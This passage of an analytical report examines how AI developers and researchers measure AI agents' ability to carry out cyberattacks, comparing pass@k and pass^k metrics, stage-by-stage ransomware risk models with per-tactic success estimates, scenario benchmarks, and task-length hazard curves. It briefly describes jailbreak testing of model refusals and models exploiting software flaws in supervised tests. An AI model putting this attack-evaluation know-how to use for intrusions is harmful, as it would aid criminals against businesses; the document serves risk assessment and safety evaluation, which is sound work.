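Falling costs are also part of why AI companies run these tests. Google DeepMind (2025) said it developed its framework for evaluating cyber capabilities partly because AI could lower attackers' costs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular estimated that a success with GPT-6 Astra cost roughly a third as much as one with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal prices per token.

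Cost per success leaves out whatever a failure costs beyond the run itself. A failed attack may expose a method that the attacker wanted to use elsewhere, or lead the police to the attacker. Suppose each failure in the four-stage example does $1,000 of such damage. The cost per success becomes

(50 + 0.784 × 1,000) / 0.216 ≈ $3,861

Raising the success rate from 21.6% to 50% would lower this to $1,100. Without the extra damage, the same improvement would lower the cost only from $231 to $100. Reliability is therefore worth far more to an attacker whose failures are expensive.

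The formula also omits the cost of finding targets and assumes that there is always another one to try. It gives no figure for an agent that has never succeeded.

### What the laboratories count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use more than one metric for cyber tests. OpenAI's metrics come from the GPT-6 Astra card and most of Anthropic's from the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, both published in September 2026. The figures for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, are from *Cybench*, where hugobowne summarizes older Anthropic results. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests of 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding software flaws.

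| Developer | Test | Attempts per task | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitBench | 5 | Full credit if any attempt fully succeeds |
| OpenAI | SRE-Bench | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | 5 | Average per run; result over 3 random runs; number of full successes |
| Anthropic | Cybench | 10 or 30 | pass@1 |
| Google DeepMind | CyberGym | Up to 5 model calls | One final report |

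ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, it defines 16 levels of progress, called flags. OpenAI makes five attempts at each flaw and, if none fully succeeds, counts every flag reached in any of them. The result can exceed a best-of-5 score, because the agent can get credit for a combination of flags it never reached in a single run. OpenAI says it scores this way because the benchmark's designers intended it. Anthropic uses three runs instead of five, so the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic also reports the average for a single uninterrupted run, which is 11.8 flags out of 16.

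Google DeepMind's agent may call the model up to five times, which the model's low price makes affordable, but it submits only one report. Its score is therefore closer to the pass@1 of a larger system than to a pass@5. Google DeepMind reports ordinary pass@1 for a separate test on complex software such as Chrome and Safari.

OpenAI's risk threshold helps explain why it looks for single successes. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. One success is enough to prove that a model can do something. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes successful attacks on a browser and an operating system in supervised tests. According to the system card, the browser attack took 29 hours to work on a version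 without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to work on the official version. Such results are good grounds for stronger safeguards, but they don't show how often the model would succeed.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both kinds of figure. The model completed nine of ten multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. The first figure suggests nearly complete ability, while the second suggests that the model often fails. An attacker deciding how many attempts to pay for would want to know both.

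OpenAI applies the old saying more directly when it tests its own defences. Some of its tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals. If an attacker gets n attempts, OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. The rate of such successes is the defender's pass^n, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@n.

Counting any success magnifies the effect of false successes. If a faulty test wrongly accepts 2% of runs, an agent that cannot do the task will have a pass@5 of about 10%. OpenAI met a related problem on ExploitBench, where GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another published flaw that it remembered. On another test, ExploitGym, OpenAI uses a second check that the agent exploited the intended flaw. This check makes sense for measuring a skill, although a real attacker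 would be content with either flaw.

### When another attempt does not help

The 91% in the ten-company example assumes independence, but real failures often share a cause. For example, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. If its chance had been 55.9% on every task, four independent attempts would have brought it to 96%. Instead, about seven in ten of the tasks it failed the first time were still unsolved after three more tries. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so extra attempts solved nearly all the tasks it had first failed. The benefit of repeated attempts therefore has to be measured for each model and test.

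Differences between targets can work for or against the attacker. Suppose the example agent can never get past one kind of defence, and succeeds 43.2% of the time against companies without it. If half of all companies have the defence, the average success rate is still 21.6%, but the value of ten operations varies greatly:

| Ten operations against | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Ten companies, each with a 21.6% chance | 91% |
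| Five companies with the defence and five without | 94% |
| Ten companies that either all have it or all lack it, with even odds | 50% |
| One company, ten times, with even odds that it has the defence | 50% |

The attacker does slightly better in the second row than in the first, because five fairly easy targets are worth more than ten moderately hard ones. The third row could describe companies that all buy their security from the same supplier.

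The last row describes a spy who wants only one ministry's files. Even if the ministry learned nothing from the failures, a thousand attempts would leave the chance of success at 50%. For this attacker, it matters a great deal whether the agent fails through bad luck, which another run may fix, or because it can never complete one of the stages.

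## The case for estimating each stage and combining the results

Suppose two agents each attempt an intrusion ten times and never finish. The first fails at reconnaissance in every run. The second gains administrator rights in all ten runs but can't keep its access afterwards. For the whole operation, pass@1, pass@10 and pass^10 are zero for both agents. Yet the second agent is only one stage away from success, and a modest improvement or a little human help might let it finish.

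Supporters of this approach would estimate the chance of success at each stage, combine the estimates, and add facts that no test of an agent measures, such as how many attackers there are and how often they try. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to describe possible attacks by kill chain stage and look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Yuan and Murphy (2026) propose a network of linked probabilities that draws on the results of AI tests. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has built such models with numerical estimates.

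### From attackers to annual damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe SaferAI's models of nine kinds of attack. At one end, an amateur tricks a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account. At the other, a state agency steals weapon designs. In between are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen logins, floods of traffic that knock out websites, and two versions each of ransomware and sabotage of power companies, one for small targets and one for large. For every kind of attack, the model calculates

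expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

This formula keeps the number of attempts separate from the chance that each one succeeds, whereas pass@k combines them, which matters for attackers who make many attempts. A gang that makes 200 attempts a year, each with a 6% chance of success, can expect 12 successes. Its pass@200 is already above 99.99%, so doubling the chance to 12% would barely change that score, although it would double the expected damage.

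Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that an attempt succeeds from its stages, which are ATT&CK tactics. They include only tactics that the attack can't succeed without, and treat each as either succeeding or failing. Experts estimate the chance that each tactic succeeds, assuming the previous one did, so the model can multiply the estimates.

The calculation starts from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Murray and colleagues took the baseline figures from crime reports, industry surveys and past cases, and had a security expert review each model. They then estimated how AI would change the figures.

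### AND, OR and CHOICE

A tactic may involve several techniques, which are specific ways of achieving its goal. The models have three rules for combining them. Suppose that one technique works with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, independently of each other:

- **AND** applies if the attacker needs both techniques. The chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
- **OR** applies if either technique is enough and the attacker can try both. The chance is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.80. Subtracting 0.30 avoids counting the cases where both work twice.
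- **CHOICE** applies if either technique is enough but the attacker can try only one. The chance is 0.6 or 0.5, depending on which one the attacker picks.

AND works like pass^2 and OR like pass@2, except that the two attempts use different methods. A model built from stages can therefore use the logic of pass^k in some places and pass@k in others. CHOICE might suit a stage where a failed attempt would alert the defenders and rule out a second attempt.

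The choice of rule can matter more than the exact probabilities. If an attack had four tactics, each with this pair of techniques, it would succeed 0.8% of the time if every tactic used the AND rule and 41% of the time if every tactic used the OR rule. An attacker who could try only one technique per tactic and always picked the better one would succeed 13% of the time.

The OR figure also depends on the two techniques succeeding independently. If the weaker technique works only on networks where the stronger one does, trying both is no better than trying the stronger one alone, and the chance of success is 0.60 instead of 0.80.

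### Ransomware against a small business

SaferAI's worked example involves a group of about ten experienced criminals who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a known software flaw, copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The table shows the baseline estimates for the group without AI. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the estimators saw a 5% chance that the value was below it and a 5% chance that it was above it.

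| Tactic | What has to work | Most likely value | Range | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, Resource Development | Finding a target and preparing tools | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Initial Access | Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Execution | Running the attackers' code | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Privilege Escalation | Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
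| Discovery | Mapping the network from inside | 85% | 70–95% | 18% |
| Lateral Movement | Reaching other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 12% |
| Collection | Gathering valuable data | 90% | 75–95% | 10% |
| Command and Control | Directing the captured machines | 90% | 80–100% | 9% |
| Exfiltration | Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 8% |
| Impact | Encrypting the company's files | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |

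Murray and colleagues estimate that ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year. Of these 2,000 attempts, 6.4%, or 128, succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery. That figure includes an average of $165,000 for ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

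If AI perfected exploitation alone, making both Initial Access and Execution certain to succeed, the chance of completing the attack in the table would rise from 6.4% to 21%. Nearly four in five attacks would still fail, so a test that covers only exploitation could make an agent look much closer to completing a full intrusion than it is. Perfecting Collection, which already succeeds 90% of the time, would raise the chance only to 7.1%.

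Persistence is missing from the table. Murray and colleagues left it out because ransomware groups often finish within a day and may not need lasting access. An agent that is very poor at persistence could therefore complete this attack but not a month of spying. Estimating each stage separately shows this.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

No experiment shows how a gang's success rate changes when it gains access to a model with a given benchmark score, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, a small workshop. It covered creating malicious software and getting it to run, which is one step of an attack on a large company. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five tasks from Cybench, the set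 of hacking puzzles, they then estimated the chance of success if that task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. The fastest human teams had needed 7 minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. The second range is wide because the experts had worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the hardest task, three experts in one group gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, while two in the other group both answered 38%. The group with the higher estimates thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The other group thought puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real malicious software, which involves many connected problems. If the other stages were unchanged,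 AI would make the whole attack almost three times as likely to succeed by the first group's estimates, and about one and a half times as likely by the second group's.

Some of the experts also asked whether "solve" meant once or consistently, and whether the AI had one attempt or several. They assumed different answers, so the stage estimates depended on a choice between pass@k and pass^k that no one had deliberately made.

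For the larger study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. These experts worked only on the small-business ransomware model. For each of ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers online and revised them. Some quantities depended on Cybench and others on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

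Human estimates for all nine models would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight by playing five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A Bayesian network, a diagram that records which quantities depend on which, links the estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for every quantity from one expert's estimates, calculates the result, and repeats this many times using different experts' estimates. This produces a range of possible results instead of a single number.

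The simulation is necessary because multiplying the most likely values can give a misleading result. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely values for the stages in the table multiply to 11%, or 3.7% if the victim's payment counts as another stage. But the simulation's most likely value for a successful attack is only 1.6%, with a range from 0.4% to 15%. For example, the estimated chance for Execution is most likely 61% but could be as low as 10%, and one or two such low values lower the whole product. The baseline's 6.4% comes from multiplying most likely values, so the simulation's 1.6% doesn't mean that AI makes attackers less successful.

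### Results and disagreements

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest increase relative to baseline in the amateur phishing attack. Expected damage fell in the other two, which modeled elite state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which by itself lowered the average, so the fall may be weak evidence about real attacks.

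None of the four factors in the damage formula accounted for most of the increase across the models. Among the tactics, Execution, Impact and Initial Access benefited most from AI, but the pattern varied from one attack to another. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. In the small-business model, the most likely damage with late-2025 AI is $103 million a year, but the range is $9 million to $1.7 billion.

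The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and less about the chance of success at each stage. Some expected AI to bring in new ransomware gangs. Others replied that the main barrier is joining a criminal network, since the ransomware group LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. They also disagreed about whether gangs would want to attack more often if that attracted the police. Test runs can't settle these questions, however many are done, because the answers depend on people's choices rather than an agent's ability.

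The simulated experts' probabilities for the small-business model were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. This makes the other eight models, which have no human estimates of AI's effect, especially uncertain.

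Murray and colleagues consider it an advantage that detailed estimates show where experts disagree. Two people who give different figures for annual damage can see whether they disagree about Lateral Movement or about the number of gangs, and look for evidence on that point.

### Testing and scoring a branching operation

Real intrusions rarely follow one fixed sequence, because an attacker who meets an obstacle can often take another route. The security company Irregular therefore uses attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each move. SaferAI decided against attack trees because no single network represents all small businesses, and a full tree would need more estimates than experts could supply. Irregular avoids this problem by building the network and letting the agent act in it.

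Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes tests at three levels. A task tests one skill, a path tests a sequence of steps along one branch, and a campaign is a full simulated attack with several possible routes. The simulated networks include security monitoring and employees with different levels of caution. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them during training. The evaluators record whether an agent chooses a bad branch, loses track of what it has done or fails to recover from its own mistakes. These failures have little chance to occur in a test of a single stage.

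A model can score well on separate tasks and still fail at scenarios that combine them. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model showed skill at single tasks, such as finding a flaw in a custom encryption scheme, but didn't complete any scenario. Irregular calls this the "composition gap". In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 similarly matched the technical depth of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on limited tasks but solved none of the scenarios, while those three models did better.

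The gap has since narrowed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved every single-skill task and completed more scenarios than GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, completed nine of ten multi-stage scenarios at least once.

These results don't count against multiplying stage estimates, but they show that it matters how the estimates are obtained. If an agent starts each stage from a clean setup prepared by the evaluators, its scores leave out the confusion and side effects it would carry over from earlier stages. Conditional estimates include those effects only if they come from agents that reached the stage on their own. SaferAI's experts had to guess the effects from benchmarks of separate tasks.

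Irregular also has a method for scoring how difficult a scenario is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* divides an operation into steps and rates each on five abilities: finding flaws, exploiting them, gathering information, deceiving people and staying hidden. A sixth ability, planning, gets one score for the whole operation. The scores usually run from 0 to 10 and describe difficulty for a human. The total is

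SOLVE+ = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

where P is the planning score and s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps. The logarithm keeps the hardest step dominant. Two steps that each score 3.0 combine to 3.7, not 6.0, before planning adds its share.

Irregular's example is a ten-step imitation of attacks by APT29, a group that many attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step, moving to another machine, has a difficulty score of 3.4. Anything below 4.0 counts as easy for a security researcher, so every step is easy. But the whole operation scores 5.4, which counts as medium. Planning contributes 0.84 of this, and the rest comes from combining the ten steps.

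A SOLVE+ score is not a probability, and a step that is easy for people may be hard for an agent. Irregular recommends publishing the step scores beside the total, because two operations with the same total can be difficult for different reasons. An evaluator could then compare the steps where agents fail with the steps that people find hard.

### Where stage estimates can go wrong

The rule that every tactic either succeeds or fails leaves out attacks that partly succeed. In the small-business model, 8.0% of attempts get as far as copying the data out, but only 6.4% also encrypt the company's files. The model therefore counts about 32 attacks a year as failures even though the criminals hold stolen data and could still demand money. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p has increasingly relied on data theft alone.

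Quality also matters at stages that nearly always succeed. Reconnaissance has a 100% success rate in the model, but careful reconnaissance finds better targets and makes later stages easier. The experts have to allow for this in their estimates for those stages.

Another simplification is that each tactic gets a single probability, however often the attacker uses it. The 65% for Lateral Movement covers every move from one machine to another. If an attack needs five independent moves, 65% overall means about 92% per move. If a method that works once keeps working, the first move might have a 65% chance and the others almost 100%. To give one figure, an expert has to assume a number of moves and how they depend on one another. An evaluator who measures an agent's success at single moves can't check the 65% without making the same assumptions.

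Small errors also compound. If each of the nine uncertain estimates in the table is 1.1 times its true value, the product is about 2.4 times its true value.

The estimates rest on little data because attackers rarely publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that their users had used AI for all 14 tactics. This finding, however, doesn't show how often attackers succeed at each stage.

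Even the figure of 200 attempts per gang is partly guesswork. Murray and colleagues chose it after three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. The two higher results come from dividing a number of successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. With the model's own rate of 6.4%, they would have been about 550 and 625.

Murray and colleagues checked the model by scaling up its ransom income to cover all ransomware criminals. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims paid in 2024, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. This match supports the total but doesn't confirm any of the stage estimates, because halving the success rate and doubling the number of attempts would give the same income.

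The benchmarks are also now too easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model on Cybench in SaferAI's calculations, scored 55%, but Irregular says that leading models now solve practically all of it. Once models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, further progress can't change any estimate that depends on it, even if the models become much better at completing whole operations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that success rates were still low on FrontierCyber, a harder test. Using harder tests in SaferAI's models would require new estimates from the experts.

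Translating a benchmark score into a level of ability also loses information. OpenAI's o3 solved five BountyBench tasks, and SaferAI's method treated it as able to solve the 14 easiest. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder ones. Murray and colleagues wanted pass@1 results, to capture what a model can do consistently, but had to use pass@3.

On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% on the 15 tasks of medium difficulty. In one of its methods, SaferAI assumed from this score that the model could solve the seven easiest tasks and none of the others. But a model that solves each of the 15 tasks half the time could get the same score. An attacker who needs one of the harder tasks solved would fail on every attempt with the first kind of model, but might need only one retry with the other.

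## Does success on repeated runs predict success across different stages?

Pass^k measures an agent's chance of succeeding at the same task k times, whereas completing an intrusion requires succeeding once at each of several different stages. If the stages are independent, an agent's average pass^4 over the tasks in a benchmark almost always overestimates its chance of completing a four-stage operation. An evaluator might still use that average as an estimate because both involve multiplying chances together.

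### Why the average pass^k overstates the chain

Suppose an operation has k independent stages, and the agent's chances of success at them are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_k. Three quantities are easy to confuse: the product of the chances, which is the agent's real chance of completing the operation; the average chance raised to the power k; and the average of the stages' pass^k scores. They always come in the same order:

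p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k ≤ (mean of p)^k ≤ mean of (p^k)

The proof takes two lines:

1. The geometric mean of the chances (the k-th root of their product) never exceeds their ordinary mean, and raising both to the power k gives the first inequality.
2. For positive x the curve x^k bends upwards, so the average of its values at several points is never below its value at the average point, which gives the second.

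With two or more stages, the three measures are equal only if every stage is equally hard. In the four-stage example, with success rates of 90%, 50%, 60% and 80%, the true chance of finishing is 0.216, the average success rate raised to the fourth power is 0.240, and the average pass^4 is 0.314. The average pass^4 is nearly 50% higher than the true chance of finishing.

An agent's average pass^k across stages can be much higher than its success rate on full operations. If an agent always succeeds at half the stages and always fails at the other half, its average pass^k is 50% for every k, however many times each stage is run, but it fails every operation that requires all the stages.

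The average can also put two agents in the wrong order:

| Success rates at the four stages | Average pass^4 | Chance of completing the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 24% | 24% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 5% | 75% | 5% |

By average pass^4 the second agent looks three times as capable. The first is almost five times as likely to finish.

Figures in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) from a hacking contest between AI agents, with a 15-minute limit, show the same effect on a small scale. The ranges given for 46 attempts match 13 that got into a machine, 6 that then captured a text requiring ordinary user access, and 1 that captured a text requiring administrator access. If each group is part of the one before, the success rates at the three stages are 28%, 46% and 17%. Averaging pass^3 across the stages gives 4.2%, about twice the 2.2% of attempts that completed all three. One success is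 far too few for a precise estimate, and the time limit may explain much of the drop.

Those three rates are conditional: each covers only the attempts that passed the earlier stages, so the inequality holds even if the stages are not independent. With unconditional rates, the inequality can fail by a wide margin. In Erdem's tests, an outage caused Claude Sonnet 4's failures to cluster in the same runs. Its average pass^3 across the three services was 27%, yet it compromised all three in 61% of runs.

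If a chain consists of k tasks drawn at random from a benchmark, an agent's chance of completing it is pass@1 to the power k. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1 in Thinkingbox, the office and customer-service benchmark. Each would therefore have a chance of about 2 in 100,000 of completing a chain of twenty random tasks from it, and GPT-6 Astra's much greater consistency would barely help. But an intrusion has particular stages, and if an agent can't complete one of them, every attempt will fail at that stage.

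### What agreement between runs reveals

Pass^k does carry information that pass@1 lacks, but the information is about how much tasks differ. For k = 2 the relation is exact:

pass^2 − (pass@1)² = variance of the success chances across tasks

In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its pass@1 is 35%, which squared is about 12%. But its pass^2 is 19%, because most of the double successes come from the easy tasks. The difference of about 7 points is the variance in success rate across tasks.

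The same calculation works on hacking tests. Codex with GPT-5 had a pass^2 of 57% on the XBOW web applications. It would have been 45% if all the challenges had been equally hard.

A much larger set of repeated runs comes from METR, a research non-profit that times people on mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed its results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of runs (one model's attempts at one task), either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Under their first assumption, that a model's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a person, the figure should have been about 60%. Two tasks that take a person the same time can evidently be very different for a model, which tends to solve one always and the other never.

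Pass@k and pass^k don't always agree this closely. Princeton's study found a substantial gap between them for every model it tested, so an evaluator can't assume that the ratio between them on one benchmark will hold on another.

### A half-life for AI agents

If success fell regularly with task length, an evaluator could predict success on a long operation from results on short tasks, without estimating each stage separately. METR's main measure, the time horizon, lends itself to this kind of prediction. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length that it completes 80% of the time.

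The simplest possible rule comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant: for each minute that a person would need, the agent has the same small chance of failing, however far it has already got. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

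0.5^(t/h)

which is the law of radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this rule, pass^k would predict success on longer operations perfectly. An agent would be exactly as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, since both probabilities equal the square of its one-hour success rate. Ord thought the likely cause was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Intrusions are also usually described as a set of steps that must all succeed.

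METR's data can test the rule. If three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% one (more exactly, 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. Under the same rule, the 99% time horizon should be only about a seventieth of the 50% one.

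The constant-hazard rule did not fit people as well. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard about 0.4% would succeed at twelve-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%.

### Ord's change of mind

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This is a more flexible curve from survival analysis, with one extra parameter, a, for its shape. The chance of completing a task is then 0.5^((t/h)^a). If a is 1, this is Ord's rule. If a is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

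The shape parameter was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton found that larger models had lower hazards overall but no systematic difference in shape, and warned that data for the weaker models were limited.

In February 2026 this persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate. He put the typical shape for AI agents at about 0.6. The change matters little near the 50% time horizon and a great deal away from it:

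| Length of task | Success with a constant hazard | Success with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% |
| Half of it | 71% | 63% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% |
| Eight times as long | 0.4% | 9% |

An agent attempting an operation much longer than its 50% time horizon would succeed over twenty times as often as a constant failure rate would predict, but it would fail more often than predicted on short tasks. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, the 80% time horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, compared with about a third under a constant rate.

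Both sets of figures are uncertain. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve, and each fitted better for seven models. The curves nearly match in the middle but diverge at the ends. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data don't show which is right. Forecasts of long intrusions depend on the high-reliability end of the curves, because a long operation needs very high reliability at each step.

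### A falling curve with constant hazards underneath

Ord raised a more basic problem in a 2025 footnote. The hazard can appear to fall when averaged over many tasks, even if it does not fall in any of them. For example, an agent might have a constant hazard within every task, but a half-life of 15 minutes on the harder half of the tasks and four hours on the easier half.

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
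|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour task, one run | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| Two-hour task, one run | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| One-hour task, two runs both succeed | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

Average success falls from 45% at one hour to 36% at two hours, whereas a single constant hazard would give 20% at two hours (0.45 squared). The figure is higher because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by the end of the first hour, so the remaining successes come from the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages in the first two rows would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes.

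In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a Weibull curve of shape a, averaged across tasks, can arise from any within-task hazard shape w equal to a or larger, given suitable differences between tasks. Zhao uses k for this within-task shape, but this report uses w to avoid confusion with the k in pass^k. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with hazards that fall within tasks (w between 0.6 and 1), stay constant (w = 1) or rise (w above 1). In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord had taken as a sign of falling hazards.

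Comparing repeated runs with longer tasks can show whether the hazard changes within tasks, as in the last row of the table. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, even if the hazard differs between tasks. If the hazard falls within tasks, the second hour is easier than the first, so one two-hour success is more likely than two one-hour successes, and if the hazard rises, it is less likely.

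An evaluator can therefore ask how many times longer tasks must be before the single-run success rate drops to pass^2. This number, the length factor, equals 2^(1/w) in Zhao's model, so it is 2 for a constant hazard, more than 2 for a falling one and less than 2 for a rising one.

The method needs several assumptions:

- Runs of a task have to be independent. Trouble on a shared server could make runs agree, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compares only runs from different batches, with a gap of at least an hour between the batches.
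- The mix of hard and easy tasks has to be the same at every length.
- METR's log-logistic curve has to describe single-run success properly.
- A two-hour task has to behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't test this, because no task in them appears at two lengths.

### What METR's runs show

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data. The older has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, the newer 228 tasks and 24,008 runs, and they share 155 tasks. "Frontier" models here are those with a 50% time horizon of at least 100 minutes. Ten results for frontier models, five in each release, rest on enough pairs of runs from different batches. Converted to length factors, they are:

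| Release | Model | Length factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15–1.70 |
| Older | o3 | 1.31 | 1.13–1.70 |
| Older | GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09–1.45 |
| Older | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12–1.73 |
| Older | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02–1.52 |
| Newer | Claude 4 Opus | 1.59 | 1.29–2.28 |
| Newer | o3 | 1.38 | 1.16–1.84 |
| Newer | GPT-5 | 1.36 | 1.17–1.76 |
| Newer | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.43 | 1.21–1.95 |
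| Newer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.21–2.07 |

Every estimate is below 2, and eight of the ten intervals lie wholly below it. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, regardless of batch, nine of the ten frontier models in the newer release had intervals wholly below 2. No model had an interval wholly above 2 in any version of the main analysis. The data therefore don't support the claim that hazards fall within tasks, and for frontier models they suggest that hazards rise.

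The result is fragile, though. METR timed people on some of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. When Zhao used only the timed tasks in the newer release, none of the ten frontier models had an interval wholly below 2. With only the estimated tasks, none of six did. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which would explain part of this, but the median length factor over all eligible models also rose, from 1.58 with every task to 1.72 with the timed tasks and 1.97, practically a constant hazard, with the estimated ones. The result was less fragile in the older release, where three of five frontier models still had intervals below 2 on timed tasks.

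A length factor below 2 also has two possible explanations. Errors may accumulate during a task, so that the agent does worse the longer it works. Or tasks that take people longer may be harder for agents by more than the extra time suggests. Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to take the second explanation seriously, since difficulty for AI doesn't rise in proportion to the time people need. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

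Separating the two explanations requires observing errors as they happen, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The models had all the facts and the plan, so any failure had to be in execution. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers altered the record of earlier turns to contain more mistakes, the models made more new ones, which shows that earlier errors can cause later ones, at least in a task this simple. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect.

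However, this effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering. Most of the frontier models in METR's data are of this kind, so the mechanism may contribute little to their length factors.

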